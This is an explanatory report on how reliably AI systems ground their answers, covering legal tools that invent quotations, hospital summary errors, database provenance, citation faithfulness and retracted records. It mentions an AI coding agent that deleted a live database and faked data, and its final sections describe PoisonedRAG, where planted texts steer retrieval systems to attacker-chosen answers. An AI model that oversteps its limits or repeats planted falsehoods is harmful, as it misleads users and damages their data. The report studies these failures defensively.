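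A full correction could change which of the two products ranks higher, but it would probably leave both well behind STARA. If Westlaw had answered "yes" in all 135 cases, its accuracy would rise by about 8 points, to 66%. On three questions that the researchers checked for every tool, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false alarms turned out to be right. Lexis+ AI might lose points, because it tends to miss laws and some of its "no" answers would be counted as wrong.

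### United States v. Farris

*United States v. Farris* (2026), a published opinion of the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, gives an unusually full account of what can happen when a busy lawyer relies on one of these tools, which benchmarks can't show. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug offences and was appealing the longer sentence he received for playing a leading role. The court had appointed Steven Howe to represent him at public expense.

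The judges became suspicious when they saw the file name of Howe's main brief, "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform. They then checked the citations and found that three quotations didn't exist:

| What the brief claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|
| The commentary on the sentencing guidelines states that mere presence or knowledge doesn't make someone a participant | The commentary is real, but the quoted sentence isn't in it |
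| *United States v. Washington* reversed a longer sentence because "simply facilitating the offense" was not enough | The quotation is not in the case, and the court had upheld the longer sentence |
| *United States v. Anthony* reversed one because there was no evidence that the defendant directed anyone | The quotation is not in the case. The defendant had conceded that he directed others, and the court reversed on a narrow point about how to count |

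The judges searched other authorities for similar wording and found none, so the quotations were not real ones attributed to the wrong source. The cited sources all exist, so checking for their existence would not catch the errors. Comparing the quotations with the sources would expose all three, but someone would have to read *Washington* to see that the brief had reversed its outcome.

Howe explained that a staff member had uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours. He admitted that the false quotations came from AI and that he hadn't checked the citations properly. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

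The evidence against CoCounsel is Howe's own account, because the court didn't test the tool or examine its output. The opinion also doesn't establish whether CoCounsel searched Westlaw's cases before it wrote the draft. If it wrote from the uploaded documents alone, the errors would resemble those of a model working from memory, even though its owner has one of the largest legal databases. A lawyer can't tell from the brand name whether a particular feature uses the database.

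The judges cited the Stanford study to warn that even tools from trusted legal providers can be inaccurate. They also rejected the idea that the fault is less serious when the cited cases are real, because in their view the Sixth Circuit had still received false quotations and misleading arguments.

### Court cases about false citations

*Farris* differs from the cases that made this problem famous, in which the cited decisions didn't exist. In the best known of these, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court matters of both kinds. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it contained 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. Some of those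 filings may have included invented cases as well.

Most known incidents seem to involve general chatbots. When the worldwide total was just over 400, Afane and colleagues wrote that the reported incidents came largely from consumer products, not commercial legal research platforms. But some do involve professional tools. Besides *Farris*, Demir mentions *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

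These counts don't show which tools are safer, because they include only errors that somebody noticed. An invented case is much easier to notice than a real one with a misstated holding. Professional tools mostly misstate real cases, so the counts probably understate their share of errors. There is also no reliable figure for how many filings used each tool. AI use in court is clearly widespread, however. Stanford HAI reported in November 2026 that more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of it.

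In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of public defenders, one defender complains that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases "that do not stand for the principles" claimed. For example, an assistant asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case that doesn't support this. This is one person's experience, but it matches what the Stanford researchers measured.

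One reason a system may cite a real case for the wrong point is that the right case is missing from the search results, and models tend to choose the closest available match. Demir measured this tendency with 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, but the words stating the case's holding (what the court decided) have been removed. The model has to pick the right holding from five, or answer that none fits. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the correct answer.

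Six general language models picked a holding anyway in 38% to 86% of those items. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini, an old model, did worst. In one item about a bankruptcy decision, all six chose the wrong holding that Demir had inserted. In a pilot test, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence in its wrong picks averaged 91%.

Demir also tested four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one, Jev, picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the items without a right answer, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the items that did have one, compared with less than 8% for the general models. Jev made about 130 fewer wrong picks than Gemini where no holding was right, but wrongly answered "none" at least 660 more times on the other items. That may still be worthwhile, since an unnecessary "none" means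 one extra search for a lawyer, while a wrong citation can end up in court.

Combining the two kinds of model worked better than using either alone. Wrong citations fell by half when the system accepted an answer only if Gemini and a decision model agreed, and sent the rest to a person. The models tested were mostly small, cheap ones on low reasoning settings, and they had no access to the cases, so the rates don't apply to Westlaw or Lexis+ AI. But the experiment shows that when a source is missing, a model can confidently cite a real but irrelevant case.

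Courts and regulators have mostly responded by holding lawyers responsible. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed a similar rule for anyone who signs a filing. Such rules protect courts but reduce the time the tools save. As Magesh and colleagues point out, lawyers must either check every proposition by hand or take a risk they can't measure.

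### Summaries of patient records

Legal tools search millions of documents for a few that matter, while hospital tools usually summarize the file of one known patient. Finding the right file is easy, but it may contain hundreds of notes, and the tool has to choose among them.

In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues released a preprint on one such tool, Epic's IP Insights, which writes summaries inside the hospital's electronic record system. They collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters at a group of seven hospitals, then built an automated detector that splits each summary into single facts and checks them for hallucinations. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises their results.

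The researchers used 30 summaries to develop the detector and 5 to validate it. In the remaining 671, it flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts. The headline's "twelve percent of time" is misleading because 11.79% is a share of facts, not summaries. The average summary contained about 60 facts, of which the detector flagged about 7.

This makes the result much worse than a legal tool's errors in 17% of answers. If each answer contains ten claims, errors in only about 2% of claims would produce that 17%. However, the measure gives every flagged fact the same weight, so a slightly wrong date counts as much as an invented diagnosis.

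The detector agreed with doctors on 96.95% of the 295 facts in the 5 validation summaries, leaving 9 disagreements. At that rate of disagreement, the true error rate would be about 9% if every disagreement were a false alarm and about 15% if every one were a missed error, and either would be serious. But 5 summaries are a very small sample, and facts in the same summary tend to be right or wrong together, so the detector's accuracy on the other 671 summaries could be noticeably different.

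Omissions may be an even bigger problem, because a doctor can check a doubtful sentence against the notes but can't tell from the summary that an allergy was left out. On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which goes a little too far, since hospital notes repeat each other and a good summary might need only a few of them. The percentage doesn't measure how many important facts were missing.

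When the tool summarized the same record twice, the two versions had identical meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so two doctors who open the same file could read different accounts of the patient. Nearly all of the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification, which is too many given its error rate.

People make mistakes in summaries too, so a fair test compares AI tools with them. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot that did this with 100 patients admitted to general medicine. An AI tool in the Epic system drafted summaries of their hospital stays, and junior doctors edited the drafts. They changed a smaller share of the AI's text than of text by physicians, but the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more errors in those that began as AI drafts. The likely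 explanation is automation bias, the tendency to trust polished output and overlook its mistakes.

The makers of all the products in this section rely on users to catch errors. Thomson Reuters, for example, tells customers to use its assistant only alongside further research. If fluent text makes people check less carefully, a low number of user corrections is poor evidence of accuracy.

A 2026 study of AI-written discharge summaries also found that omissions were the biggest obstacle, according to TechTarget. The study reported less burnout among doctors even though the tool didn't save them time. Doctors can evidently like a tool that isn't yet reliable, so satisfaction surveys can't replace a count of errors.

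The Australian test described earlier found that retrieval clearly helps models answer general clinical questions, as opposed to questions about a patient's file. But the models in that test searched the open web, where outdated and foreign rules appear alongside current ones. Giving the same models the same questions with a maintained clinical database instead would show how much of the remaining error comes from the sources and how much from the model.

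## Can an answer be traced back to the record it came from?

When a database answers a query by itself, software can work out exactly which rows produced each line of the result. A record of where data came from is called its provenance. Provenance is much harder to establish once a language model turns the result into sentences.

### Which rows and which cells

Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished two kinds of provenance. Why-provenance identifies the source rows that account for a row in the result, and where-provenance identifies the cells its values came from.

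The survey *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains why-provenance through witnesses. A witness is a set of rows that is enough to put a given line in the result. For the standing question, {M1} is a witness for Alvorin. The set {M1, M2} is also a witness, but M2 adds nothing, so only minimal witnesses are useful.

Suppose the pharmacist asks "Is any tarvastin medicine authorised?" instead. The answer "yes" has two minimal witnesses, {M1} and {M3}, because either Alvorin or Corvelin is enough. Lineage, an older method, would list both rows together as contributors, so a reader couldn't tell that the answer needs only one of them.

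Where-provenance is narrower. For the word "Alvorin" in the result, it includes only the name cell of M1. The cells for ingredient, status and year are the reason Alvorin qualifies, but they aren't part of its where-provenance. A link to the name cell alone would therefore give the pharmacist little to check, and a link to the whole row would be better.

Where-provenance also depends on how someone writes the query. A query that joins `medicines` with `sales` can take the medicine's ID from either table. Both versions return the same ID, but from different cells.

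### Provenance polynomials

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, developed a more informative method. Each row gets a symbol, and the database calculates with these symbols as it runs the query. Multiplication means that the query used rows together, as in a join, while addition means that there are alternative ways to reach the same result. A filter multiplies a row's symbol by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it fails. For "Is any tarvastin medicine authorised?", this gives

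```
M1·1 + M2·0 + M3·1 + M4·0 = M1 + M3
```

Setting a row's symbol to 0 and the others to 1 shows whether the answer would still hold without that row. Without M3 the sum is 1, so the answer is still "yes", and the same is true without M1. The sum is 0 only if both rows are missing. The polynomial for the standing question is just M1, so deleting that row removes Alvorin from the result.

A join produces products. If the register has two rows of Alvorin's sales in the North, S1 for January and S2 for February, then Alvorin's place in a list of tarvastin medicines sold there has the polynomial

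```
M1·S1 + M1·S2 = M1·(S1 + S2)
```

Alvorin stays on the list without either one of the sales rows, but not without M1.

The symbols can also stand for events, with addition read as "or" and multiplication as "and". If M1 and M3 each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the "yes" has a 0.25% chance of losing all its support, because both would have to be wrong. The answer to the standing question has a 5% chance of losing its support. Green and colleagues prove that a system can compute the polynomial once, substitute values later, and get the same result as if it had run the query on those values. This works for values in any commutative semiring, a structure where addition and multiplication follow the usual rules but subtraction may not be possible.

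In one example, two lines of a query result both have rows r and s as contributors, but their polynomials are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. The squares appear because the query joins a table with itself and can use the same row twice. If row s turns out to be unreliable, setting it to 0 removes the second line and leaves the first. A plain list of contributors couldn't show this difference, because it would be the same for both lines.

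The 2007 method covers filters, joins, unions and the choice of columns, but not queries about what is absent, such as "Which authorised medicines have no sales?"

A similar limit affects the standing question. Row M1 explains why Alvorin is in the result, but not why it is the only medicine there. Adding a row, M5, could make "Alvorin is the only one" false without changing M1. That claim therefore depends on the whole table and the query.

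### Source, time and responsibility

Someone who wants to rely on an answer may also need to know which version of the register it used, when, and who was responsible. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a standard way to record this. It describes provenance in terms of entities (things, such as a file), activities (such as running a query) and agents (people, organisations or software with some responsibility). For the pharmacist's query, the record might include:

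| Relation in PROV | Example |
|---|---|
| An activity used an entity | The query at 10:15 used the 4 December version of the register |
| An activity generated an entity | The query generated the one-line result |
| An entity derives from another | The result derives from that version of the register |
| An entity has a responsible agent | The regulator is responsible for the register |

Under the PROV standard, use doesn't prove derivation. If an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Users of the standard must establish by other means that a derivation took place. For an SQL query, the database can calculate this.

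### Citations that a model writes

A model produces the citation "M1" the same way it produces the rest of the sentence, by predicting likely text. Software can record that M1 was in the prompt, but in the terms of PROV, the W3C provenance standard, that shows only that the model used M1 as input, not that the answer was derived from it.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Citations that a system adds after writing the answer can't meet the second condition.

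A model that cites as it writes at least has the sources in its prompt. Wallat and colleagues tested one such model, Cohere's Command R+, on questions that people had asked Google, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They took a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. Then they asked the question again. A bare phrase tacked onto a passage supports nothing, so the model had no good reason to cite it. It often did:

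| Passage with the added phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited the first time | 57% |
| Cited the first time for something else | 55% |

This is good evidence that the model sometimes chose citations by matching words. But the study's summary overstates the result when it says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited, and ordinary passages are not altered to mislead it. The researchers also tested only one model, now old, in a compressed form.

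If a pharmacist opens M1 and finds that it supports the answer, they can use the answer regardless of how the model produced it. Faithfulness matters more to the operator, who needs to know that answers will change when the register changes.

### Counting good citations

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of citation quality. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Here is a short answer about the register:

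| Statement | Citations | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Alvorin is authorised | M1 | Yes |
| Alvorin's approval dates from 2009 | M1, M4 | Yes, by M1 |
| Besotan is no longer authorised | None | No |
| Corvelin's approval dates from 2018 | None | No |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations are good, so precision is 67%. Both scores are below 100% even though all four statements are true, because neither measures correctness.

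Both measures are necessary because a system that cited every record after every sentence would have excellent recall but very low precision. When a statement needs two sources, both citations count as good even though neither is enough alone. For example, "Alvorin and Corvelin contain tarvastin" needs both M1 and M3.

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people check the answers of four search engines to 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less precise citations (a correlation of −0.96), possibly because engines that copied closely from their sources cited them accurately but included irrelevant material. A correlation that strong presumably compares the four engines' averages, so it is weak evidence of a general rule.

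Definitions of citation precision still vary. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, counts a citation towards precision if the source supports "some key points" of the statement. A source that confirms only Alvorin's ingredient could therefore count as support for a sentence about its ingredient and price, so *DEEPRUBRIC*'s scores aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues'.

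### Medical answers and research reports

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes SourceCheckup, an automated test of citations in medical answers. It generates questions from Mayo Clinic pages, the doctors' reference work UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. It then splits each answer into statements and has GPT-4 compare them with the sources the answer cites. The researchers tested five models on 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Doctors reviewed hundreds of these pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

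GPT-4 with web search did best, but its sources didn't support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. It once recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, but the source covered only biphasic ones, which use less energy. Its citations were worst for questions from Reddit, where only 30% of its answers had full support and the people asking were least able to check them.

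These preprint results may even be a little generous, because a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, not necessarily the one beside it. They are also nearly three years old. Newer models do better on some parts of the task, as Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found in *Cited but Not Verified*. They had 14 models write research reports from the web and checked the citations in three ways:

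| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

GPT-5.4's citations almost always lead to a working page about the right subject, but about half the time the page doesn't support the claim. The true rate of support may be somewhat higher. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding sentences that had no citation, though it may have been meant for only some of them. The language model used to check support also counted uncertain cases as failures.

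When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so checking only those two features would have missed the decline.

Some citation errors arise when agents pass material to each other. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent's output with the material that agent received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that writes the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's citation errors. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the information was in the material it received, but the citations were missing, incomplete or lost at an earlier step. These shares are approximate because an automatic judge labelled the errors,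 and it chose the same label as people for only 76% of 50 test sentences.

### What the repairs guarantee

Several methods can strengthen the link between an answer and its source, but they guarantee very different things:

| Method | Guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match quotations character by character | The quoted words are in the source | The quotation may mislead or be irrelevant |
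| Have software insert database values | Each inserted value equals the one in a particular cell | The model may choose the wrong cell |
| Show the query beside the answer | The user can see which conditions the database applied | The query may not fit the question |
| Check each claim with a second model | None | The second model may miss errors |
| Have a model check the text with SQL | The database runs each query exactly | The model may write the wrong query or misjudge the result |

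A simple text search can check whether a quotation appears in its source, and would have caught the false quotations attributed to real sources in the *Farris* brief. Some developers also make their products show where in a source the information came from. Anthropic's Citations API, for example, returns references to particular characters in a document, according to Onweller and colleagues.

An exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out its context. Suppose a notice reads "Besotan is authorised until 31 May 2019". The quotation "Besotan is authorised" matches the notice character by character but omits the expiry date. Hirsch and colleagues found missing context in 3.8% of the passages that AI-Q copied from web pages, while 70.8% of the sentences in its researcher agent's notes had a hallucination or a citation error. Copying isn't always safer. In another system, MS-Agent, 6.4%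 of copied passages lacked context, while summaries of single documents had errors in 0.9% of sentences.

Giving the writing agent copied passages instead of notes, and telling it not to use information without a citation, raised citation recall by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7 points without making the reports worse. This is a useful gain from simple changes, but most of the errors remain.

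### Values that the model never writes

For a register, a stricter option is to keep the model from writing database values at all. It writes a sentence with placeholders, and ordinary software fills them in:

```
{M1.name} has been authorised since {M1.approved}.
```

When the software produces "Alvorin has been authorised since 2009", each inserted value has exact where-provenance because the software copied it from a cell it can identify. If the regulator corrects the year, the software can update the sentence without running the model again.

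The model could still write `{M3.approved}` as the second placeholder, which would give Alvorin the year 2018. A rule that both placeholders must refer to the same row would catch this. But no such rule would catch the sentence "{M1.name} was withdrawn in {M1.approved}", which uses the wrong verb with the right values. Google's DataGemma had a related problem. Software fetched its official figures exactly, but often for the wrong statistic.

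Placeholders also don't help with the claim that Alvorin is the only qualifying medicine, because no single cell can support it. If the screen also shows the query's conditions and the version of the register, the pharmacist can check this claim by repeating the search. The two methods work well together, and neither requires a second model.

### Checking claims with another model

Free text, such as a medicine's leaflet, doesn't store each fact in its own cell, so software can't check an answer just by comparing values. Usually, a second model checks the answer claim by claim instead, as in the study of hospital summaries. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues that medical systems need this even when they use retrieval, because doctors have to be able to trace and correct individual claims in a long answer.

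*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that small specialised checkers, such as MiniCheck and Vectara's HHEM, match large models on this task at a fraction of the cost. But their verdicts are still predictions and can be wrong. Suppose a checker removes 90% of the unsupported claims and 5% of the supported ones. If 100 out of 1,000 claims are unsupported, 10 of them will remain, and the answer will lose 45 supported claims. That is a big improvement, but it would be misleading to label the remaining claims as verified.

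### Fact-checking with SQL

Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, use SQL to check a finished answer. In their system, TeQHallu, a language model builds a small database from the reference documents instead of using an existing register. The model then writes queries to look up the answer's claims in that database, and compares the results with its initial assessment before giving a verdict.

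One answer listed foods that contain gluten. To check it, the model built a table of foods from the reference passages and queried the table for everything with gluten. The answer included bran and germ, which weren't in the results. The same model had also checked the answer directly, but it flagged the answer for a different reason and missed these two foods.

They tested the method on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked the hallucinations. In the next table, precision is the share of flagged answers that really contained a hallucination, and recall is the share of answers with hallucinations that the method flagged. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are. All but the last method use Gemini 2.5 Flash:

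| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 48.2% | 95.4% | 61.6% |
| Check claim by claim | 53.3% | 91.7% | 65.7% |
| TeQHallu | 61.7% | 88.9% | 71.3% |
| RAG-HAT, a model trained for the task | 82.4% | 74.4% | 78.0% |

TeQHallu raises fewer false alarms than the direct check but misses more than twice as many hallucinations (11.1% against 4.6%). A pharmacy might prefer the direct check, since a missed error could harm a patient, while a false alarm wastes a minute of someone's time.

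The benefit also depends on the model. SQL raised F1 from 64.9% to 67.2% with Qwen3 and from 64.3% to 65.4% with Llama 3.3. It made almost no difference with the small open model GPT-OSS (68.7% without SQL, 68.6% with it). So most of the evidence that SQL helps a lot comes from one model.

Vukovic and colleagues inspected 150 of the databases and found that 22 had lost information from the documents. TeQHallu gave the wrong verdict in 8 of those 22 cases and in 8 of the 128 cases with complete databases. They conclude that most errors come from the model's reasoning and not from the databases. But half of the errors occurred with incomplete databases, where a wrong verdict was almost six times as likely.

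The final system leaves the verdict to the model because F1 fell to 39.7% when a strict comparison of database entries decided it. The verdict is therefore not as exact as the SQL. The system calls the model five times for each answer and uses about five times as much input as a direct check.

With an existing register, the model wouldn't have to build the database, so no information would be lost in that step. To check "Besotan is authorised", the model would only have to look up Besotan's status. TeQHallu did best on texts written from structured data, with an F1 of 88.4%, which gives some reason for optimism. But the direct check also did well on these texts, at 85.0%, and the study didn't test a maintained register.

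### Do people open the sources?

A citation protects users only if someone checks it. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors said they check the references a model provides and that doing so gives them a sense of security. One doctor uses Perplexity, an AI search engine, because it shows its sources. Some also rely on their own knowledge or on whether an answer feels right.

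Interviews like these can't measure how often doctors open a source, since people may remember being more careful than they were. The doctors also said they looked at a source's reliability and methods. That is sensible, but it doesn't establish that the source supports the claim, and most of the failures Onweller and colleagues found were claims their sources didn't support.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the user's purpose. Ordinary citations often help answer only the first, and sometimes not even that. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test on orthopaedic guidelines, only 49.34% of the model's references had entirely correct details. The test didn't cover whether the references supported the advice.

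According to the same paper on misinformation, checking becomes an extra task after the user already has a convenient answer. A register can make that task very small. The screen could show the row for Alvorin, rather than a link, directly below the sentence, with the ingredient, status and year highlighted. Click logs wouldn't show whether people read the row, but researchers could run a trial with deliberate errors in some answers and count how many pharmacists notice them.

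## What happens when the database is wrong, out of date or tampered with?

A grounded answer repeats any error in the record it relies on, and the citation can make the false answer more convincing. If a clerk mistakenly changes Besotan's status in the medicines register to "authorised", a pharmacist who opens the cited record, M2, to check the answer will find the same error there.

The checks described so far don't catch errors in the database, because they only compare the answer with the record. Grounding can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as it often did for GPT-4o in the experiments by Wu and colleagues.

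Database errors also account for a larger share of wrong answers as models improve. Suppose 1% of the rows that people ask about are wrong. The database then causes about one in six wrong answers if the model misreads 5% of records, and about two in three if it misreads 0.5%.

### Withdrawn records

Some records were acceptable when they entered the collection but no longer are. Retracted scientific papers are a good test case, because they usually stay online with a notice attached.

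Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. The questions had the form "Which study concludes that...?", so it was correct to name the retracted paper. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on a retracted paper and mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the study gives both numbers). The other 27 or 28 answers were at fault because they didn't warn that the paper had been retracted.

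People more often ask about a subject than about a particular study. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested both kinds of request on nine free tools in the summer of 2025. They chose 15 retracted papers and asked five questions about each. Two asked for an overview of the topic and its important articles, one asked for a summary of the paper, and the last two asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. Results for six of the tools were:

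| Tool | Papers with all five answers right | Papers that appeared in an overview without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| ScienceOS | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Consensus | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

The last three tools, which are made for research, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them rely on fixed databases that their makers don't regularly synchronise with sources such as PubMed, the main index of medical papers, but the study can't confirm this. The first column is a harsh measure, since a tool that recognised every retraction but couldn't explain the reasons would score zero. The second column is more relevant to an ordinary user, and even the best tool in that column presented two retracted papers as sound.

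Models without a live source often fail to identify retracted papers, even when asked directly. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. In 82% to 88% of cases, they answered that the paper had not been retracted. They made only 55 false claims of retraction for 34,070 sound papers, but a model that always answered "not retracted" would make none, so the low number is little evidence that they can tell retracted papers from sound ones.

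In an earlier test, Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 30 times to evaluate each of 217 papers that had been retracted or publicly questioned. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the problem.

### Status and date fields

A retraction is a fact about a paper that the paper's original text doesn't contain, so a better reader can't find it there. The store needs a field for it, and the query needs to use that field:

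```
SELECT title FROM papers
WHERE topic = 'stem cells'
  AND retracted_on IS NULL
  AND status_checked_on >= DATE '2026-12-01';
```

The second condition keeps papers with no retraction date, but a blank date can mean either that the paper has not been retracted or that nobody has checked. The third condition therefore requires a recent check against the publisher's notices. Papers that fail only this condition may well be sound, so the system can list them separately as unchecked.

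How often the store needs updating depends on how fast the facts change. If changes arrive evenly through the year, a rough estimate is

```
outdated rows at any moment ≈ (status changes per day) × (days between updates) / 2
```

If 200 medicines in a register change status each year, updating the database monthly leaves about eight rows wrong on an average day. Updating it nightly, as EMA does with its tables, leaves at least one row wrong about a quarter of the time.

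Deleting withdrawn records removes the evidence that corrects outdated information the model learned in training. If the register had no row for Besotan, nothing in the prompt would contradict what the model had learned about the medicine from 2013. Keeping the row with the status "withdrawn" lets the system answer a question about Besotan correctly and still leave it off a list of current medicines.

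### Machine-written entries

Models can also add false entries to the collections that other models later search. In Yao and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3 invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, Grok 3 in 15 and ChatGPT-4o in 5. Eleven of Grok's invented references had a title, a first author, a journal and a year.

If a researcher copies a reference to a non-existent work into a paper, an index that builds entries from reference lists may create a record for that work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses non-existent citations as large-scale evidence of hallucination outside the laboratory. It cites Naddaf and Quill's article "Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature".

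Yao and colleagues measured how often models invent references, but not how many of those references reach an index. Authors and editors will catch some of them. Those that get through do extra harm, because the usual way to expose an invented reference is to search for its title, and that search will now find a match in the index.

Errors can also enter a database through summaries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes an AI agent's deletion of a customer's database in July 2025 and refers to "permanent data loss". But the customer, a business called SaaStr, says it got the data back. The entry is dated 19 July, so it may have been written before the recovery, but a system that retrieved it today would still repeat the error and cite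 the OECD for it.

The OECD labels its summary "AI generated" and asks readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view. That is fair warning to a person who reads the whole page, but software that splits the page into chunks may separate the label from the sentences it applies to. The words "permanent data loss", for example, appear in a later paragraph than the label. A column recording who or what wrote each entry would survive the splitting, and a query could filter on it. The provenance standards described earlier have a place for this information.

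### Planted texts

The false records discussed so far were accidental. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, tested what someone could do by adding false records on purpose.

The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, and wants a RAG system to give that answer whenever a user asks the question. In the harder of two versions of the attack, the attacker can only add a few texts to the database, and can't read it, can't use the model and knows nothing about the search software. A planted text works only if it resembles the question closely enough for the search to return it and leads the model to the false answer.

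With five planted texts per question in a store of 2,681,468, the systems gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The attack also worked on larger and more elaborate systems, though less well on some of them:

| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Chatbot with 21 million Wikipedia passages | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| CRAG, which first grades the retrieved texts | 78% | 76% | 74% |
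| Agent that searches in several steps | 72% | 58% | 52% |

The size of the collection offers little protection, even though five planted texts in 2.7 million is only about one in 536,000. The search passes on only the five texts closest to the question, so a planted text competes only with the few genuine ones nearby. In the basic system, about 96% of the texts retrieved for Natural Questions were planted.

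The planted texts are also hard for an operator to notice by testing the system on ordinary questions. When Zou and colleagues put 1,000 unrelated questions to the same store, planted texts turned up in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

These models were of the GPT-4 generation or older. The best newer models were harder to mislead in Zhou and colleagues' test, but that test changed only one statement in the evidence and didn't fill the search results with planted texts.

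The attacker must also be able to add texts. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of its documents. Only staff can change a medicines register, so an attack would require a dishonest insider or a stolen password. But an exact filter offers no protection against an attacker with that access. If the attacker adds a fifth medicine with the ingredient tarvastin, the status "authorised" and the year 2010, the query will return it every time.

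### How the defences held up

Zou and colleagues tried some simple defences. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Removing duplicate texts changed nothing, because the planted texts all differed. Retrieving 50 texts instead of five helped more. Only about a tenth of the retrieved texts were then planted, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

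A more principled defence is to keep the texts apart. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced, divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. In a simplified version, each passage casts one vote. Each planted passage can then take at most one vote from the right answer and give one to a false answer. If the right answer has a votes without any tampering, its closest rival has b, and the attacker controls m passages, the right answer still wins when

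```
a − b > 2m
```

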